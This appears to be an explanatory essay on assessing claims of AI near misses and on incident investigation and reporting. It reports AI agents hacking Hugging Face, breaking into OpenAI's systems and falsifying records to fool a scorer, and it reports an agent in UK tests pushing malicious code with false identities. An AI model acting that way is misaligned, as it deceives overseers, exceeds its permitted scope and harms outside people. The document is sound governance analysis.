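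Near misses bring campaigners the attention and donations they need. Researchers who study AI disasters also have an interest in showing that their subject matters. Newspapers gain readers from alarming stories, and some have other disputes with the companies. The New York Times, for example, told readers that it was suing OpenAI over copyright. Its account of the July investigation also appeared in The Indian Express as *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

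An interest like these makes a person's word weaker evidence, but it does not make the claim false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI incident in ten is a near miss for something serious. A careful investigator says "near miss" about 80 per cent of the real ones and 5 per cent of the others. When she says it, the probability that she is right is:

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

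A campaigner who wants attention says it about 90 per cent of the real ones and 60 per cent of the others. When he says it, the probability is:

0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

His word is weak evidence, but it still raises the probability of a near miss slightly, from 0.1 to 0.14. Someone who hears him and concludes that there was no near miss has therefore changed their estimate in the wrong direction. The sensible response is to look for evidence that doesn't depend on him, such as the logs.

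When judging bias, it also matters whether people lose something by speaking. According to Zvi, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who left Anthropic and warned of human extinction, has pledged to give away his equity. That makes greed a poor explanation for his warning, though he could be sincere and still be wrong.

### The outages of November 2026

The suspicion that superintelligence had caused November's outages is a good example of a checkable claim. Microsoft's email service failed on 12 November. On 13 November, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped flights across the United States for nearly five hours, and over the next three days airlines cancelled or delayed more than 18,000 flights. Customers of several banks had trouble on 16 November. That evening Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security Secretary, appeared on Fox News.

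The New Republic's *Markwayne Mullin's Strategy for FAA Mess Is to Push Wild Theories* quotes Mullin as saying that "one guy that's very smart with tech" had suggested to him that AI programs were rewriting code and overwhelming older systems that could not keep up. Mullin thought this made sense and said he didn't always believe in coincidences. He also said he was 98 per cent certain there had been no cyberattack. That figure did not address whether AI was responsible, though a viewer could easily have connected the two.

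IBTimes UK's *Markwayne Mullin Cites 'Guy That's Very Smart With Tech' on AI Theory* (2026) reports that Mullin's cybersecurity agency had told him the outages were unrelated. Microsoft said that AI agents had not caused its failure, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software fault. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026), which draws on Reuters, notes that Mullin offered no technical evidence. It traces the FAA's trouble to a router that the contractor L3Harris had installed in Arkansas. The government's network then received about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, which disrupted communications and radar at 17 of the FAA's 22 centres for high-altitude traffic.

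There was some reason to suspect AI. The FAA had launched a new AI system for managing flights three days earlier, although officials denied any connection. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) also places the outages at a time when AI was speeding up the discovery of software bugs. But two events happening in the same week is only a reason to investigate, and a longer list of outages does not strengthen the case if each had its own cause.

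The technical explanations come from interested parties as well. According to The Daily Beast's *New Theory Emerges After Flight Disaster Goon's Outage Chaos*, L3Harris said on 30 November that two types of router had been incompatible and that a recent cable upgrade had worsened the problem. That explanation reflects better on L3Harris than a careless installation would. The company that owns the router's manufacturer had said that its equipment was working as configured. But both companies described specific machines that investigators could test, whereas Mullin never named an AI program. As of early December, no evidence supports his theory.

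### What a credible investigation needs

Near-miss claims about AI are hard to check because most of the evidence belongs to the company responsible. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that, days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, METR called for outside experts to lead investigations of such incidents, or at least review them in depth. METR wanted these experts to be able to run the models involved and examine the training data, and to investigate whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

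METR's staff were then able to investigate the attack themselves, with a colleague from Redwood Research, but on much narrower terms. The table compares these terms with those under which the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent government agency, investigates American air accidents.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | The NTSB |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | OpenAI chose the dates and excluded the later break-in to its own systems | The agency decides what to examine |
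| Time | Six days on site, over three visits | Often a year or more |
| Payment | No fee, but about 400,000 dollars' worth of free access to OpenAI's models | Public funding |
| Records | More than 1,000 transcripts, which the researchers could study only in OpenAI's offices | The agency takes charge of the wreckage and flight recorders, and can demand documents by law |
| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public | The agency writes and publishes its own findings |

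The short visits limited the investigation. OpenAI first invited the researchers for only two days. Ajeya Cotra told The New York Times that their view of the incident changed greatly over the six days, and that they didn't learn how the agents had organised themselves until the last day. There were too many long transcripts to read in that time, so the researchers had AI models analyse them. Hjalmar Wijk, another of the three, said that these models were "very credulous" and often accepted the agents' own reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, the third, jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation".

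OpenAI's control over publication seems to have done less harm than it could have. Wijk and colleagues write that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But it limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while their private report to the company had included more than a hundred. They also admit that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They say this affected some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their findings.

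That admission makes them more trustworthy, but it also shows why good intentions are not enough. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said the investigation covered only a small part of what happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thought the agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems probably mattered more. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for the restrictions and asked for the access and editorial independence that the NTSB has.

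When the NTSB investigates an aviation accident, it lets airlines and manufacturers take part because they know the aircraft best, but it does not let them write its conclusions. American law bars the agency from releasing cockpit sound recordings, so it publishes transcripts. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that outsiders already inspect aircraft and nuclear systems whose makers also want to protect their secrets. AI companies could probably protect theirs in similar ways.

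A full investigation of the July attack would need the logs from May onwards, including those from OpenAI's own systems, and permission to publish whatever it found. Anyone who then called the attack a near miss would still have to say what would have had to be different for it to end in disaster. Investigators could test part of that claim by rerunning the models with more time or a different task.

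### Do companies have to report near misses?

International aviation rules call for an investigation not only of accidents but also of "serious incidents", in which an accident was highly probable. Most laws on AI incidents start from harm that has already happened. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compared the main ones:

| Rule | What companies must report | Near misses? |
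|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | No |
| California's SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer | In part |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same incidents as in California | In part |

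The European deadlines range from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California normally allows 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its clause on deception applies when a model tricks its developer to get round controls or monitoring and this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but it excludes tests designed to produce that behaviour.

It is unclear whether that clause would cover the July attack. The agents falsified parts of their own records, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer during a test designed to make them hack. Lawyers could dispute whether the test was also designed to make them deceive OpenAI, and whether the falsified records raised the risk of catastrophe. The state's clause on loss of control would not apply, because it requires a death or an injury.

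Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The New York Times that he believed the July attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies still choose whether to report such events. He wants companies to be required to report containment failures, and he supports two bills in Congress, one of which would create independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models. Toh (2026) argues in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should examine systemic failures as a step towards regulation. Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* on 30 November that companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

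Voluntary schemes already cover events that did no harm. In September OpenAI began to publish reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. Employees flag possible incidents, safety staff investigate, and the company decides which cases to make public (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026). OpenAI has a separate process for large investigations, which it says would have included the Hugging Face attack. It warns that the published cases cannot show how often such behaviour occurs. Estimating the frequency would require the number of attempts and the number that barriers blocked, and few companies publish either.

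On 16 October, three American government agencies published voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents, in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits on its task without anyone telling it to. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article, argues that countries also need a shared format for near-miss reports. Its main example comes from tests that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real projects or people. One agent tried to add malicious code to open-source software and used false identities to press the volunteer maintainer, who refused. The institute found no resulting harm, so a law that covers only incidents causing harm would miss the case, although a more trusting volunteer might have accepted the code.

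In aviation, NASA has collected confidential reports of safety problems from pilots, air traffic controllers and others since 1976. The FAA generally does not punish pilots for accidental violations that they report promptly. NASA runs the scheme because people are more willing to admit mistakes to an organisation that cannot take away their licence. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely used equivalent for AI.

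*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a brief by the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might adopt, but makes no recommendations. It does give a good reason for sharing incident reports, which is that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. Qinghua Lu, a panel member, said that incident reporting and independent scrutiny had helped other industries, but that existing practices might not be enough for more capable agents.

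If companies start to share near misses, the number of known cases will probably jump. Newspapers may then report that AI has suddenly become more dangerous, when the only change is that people have started recording the incidents.
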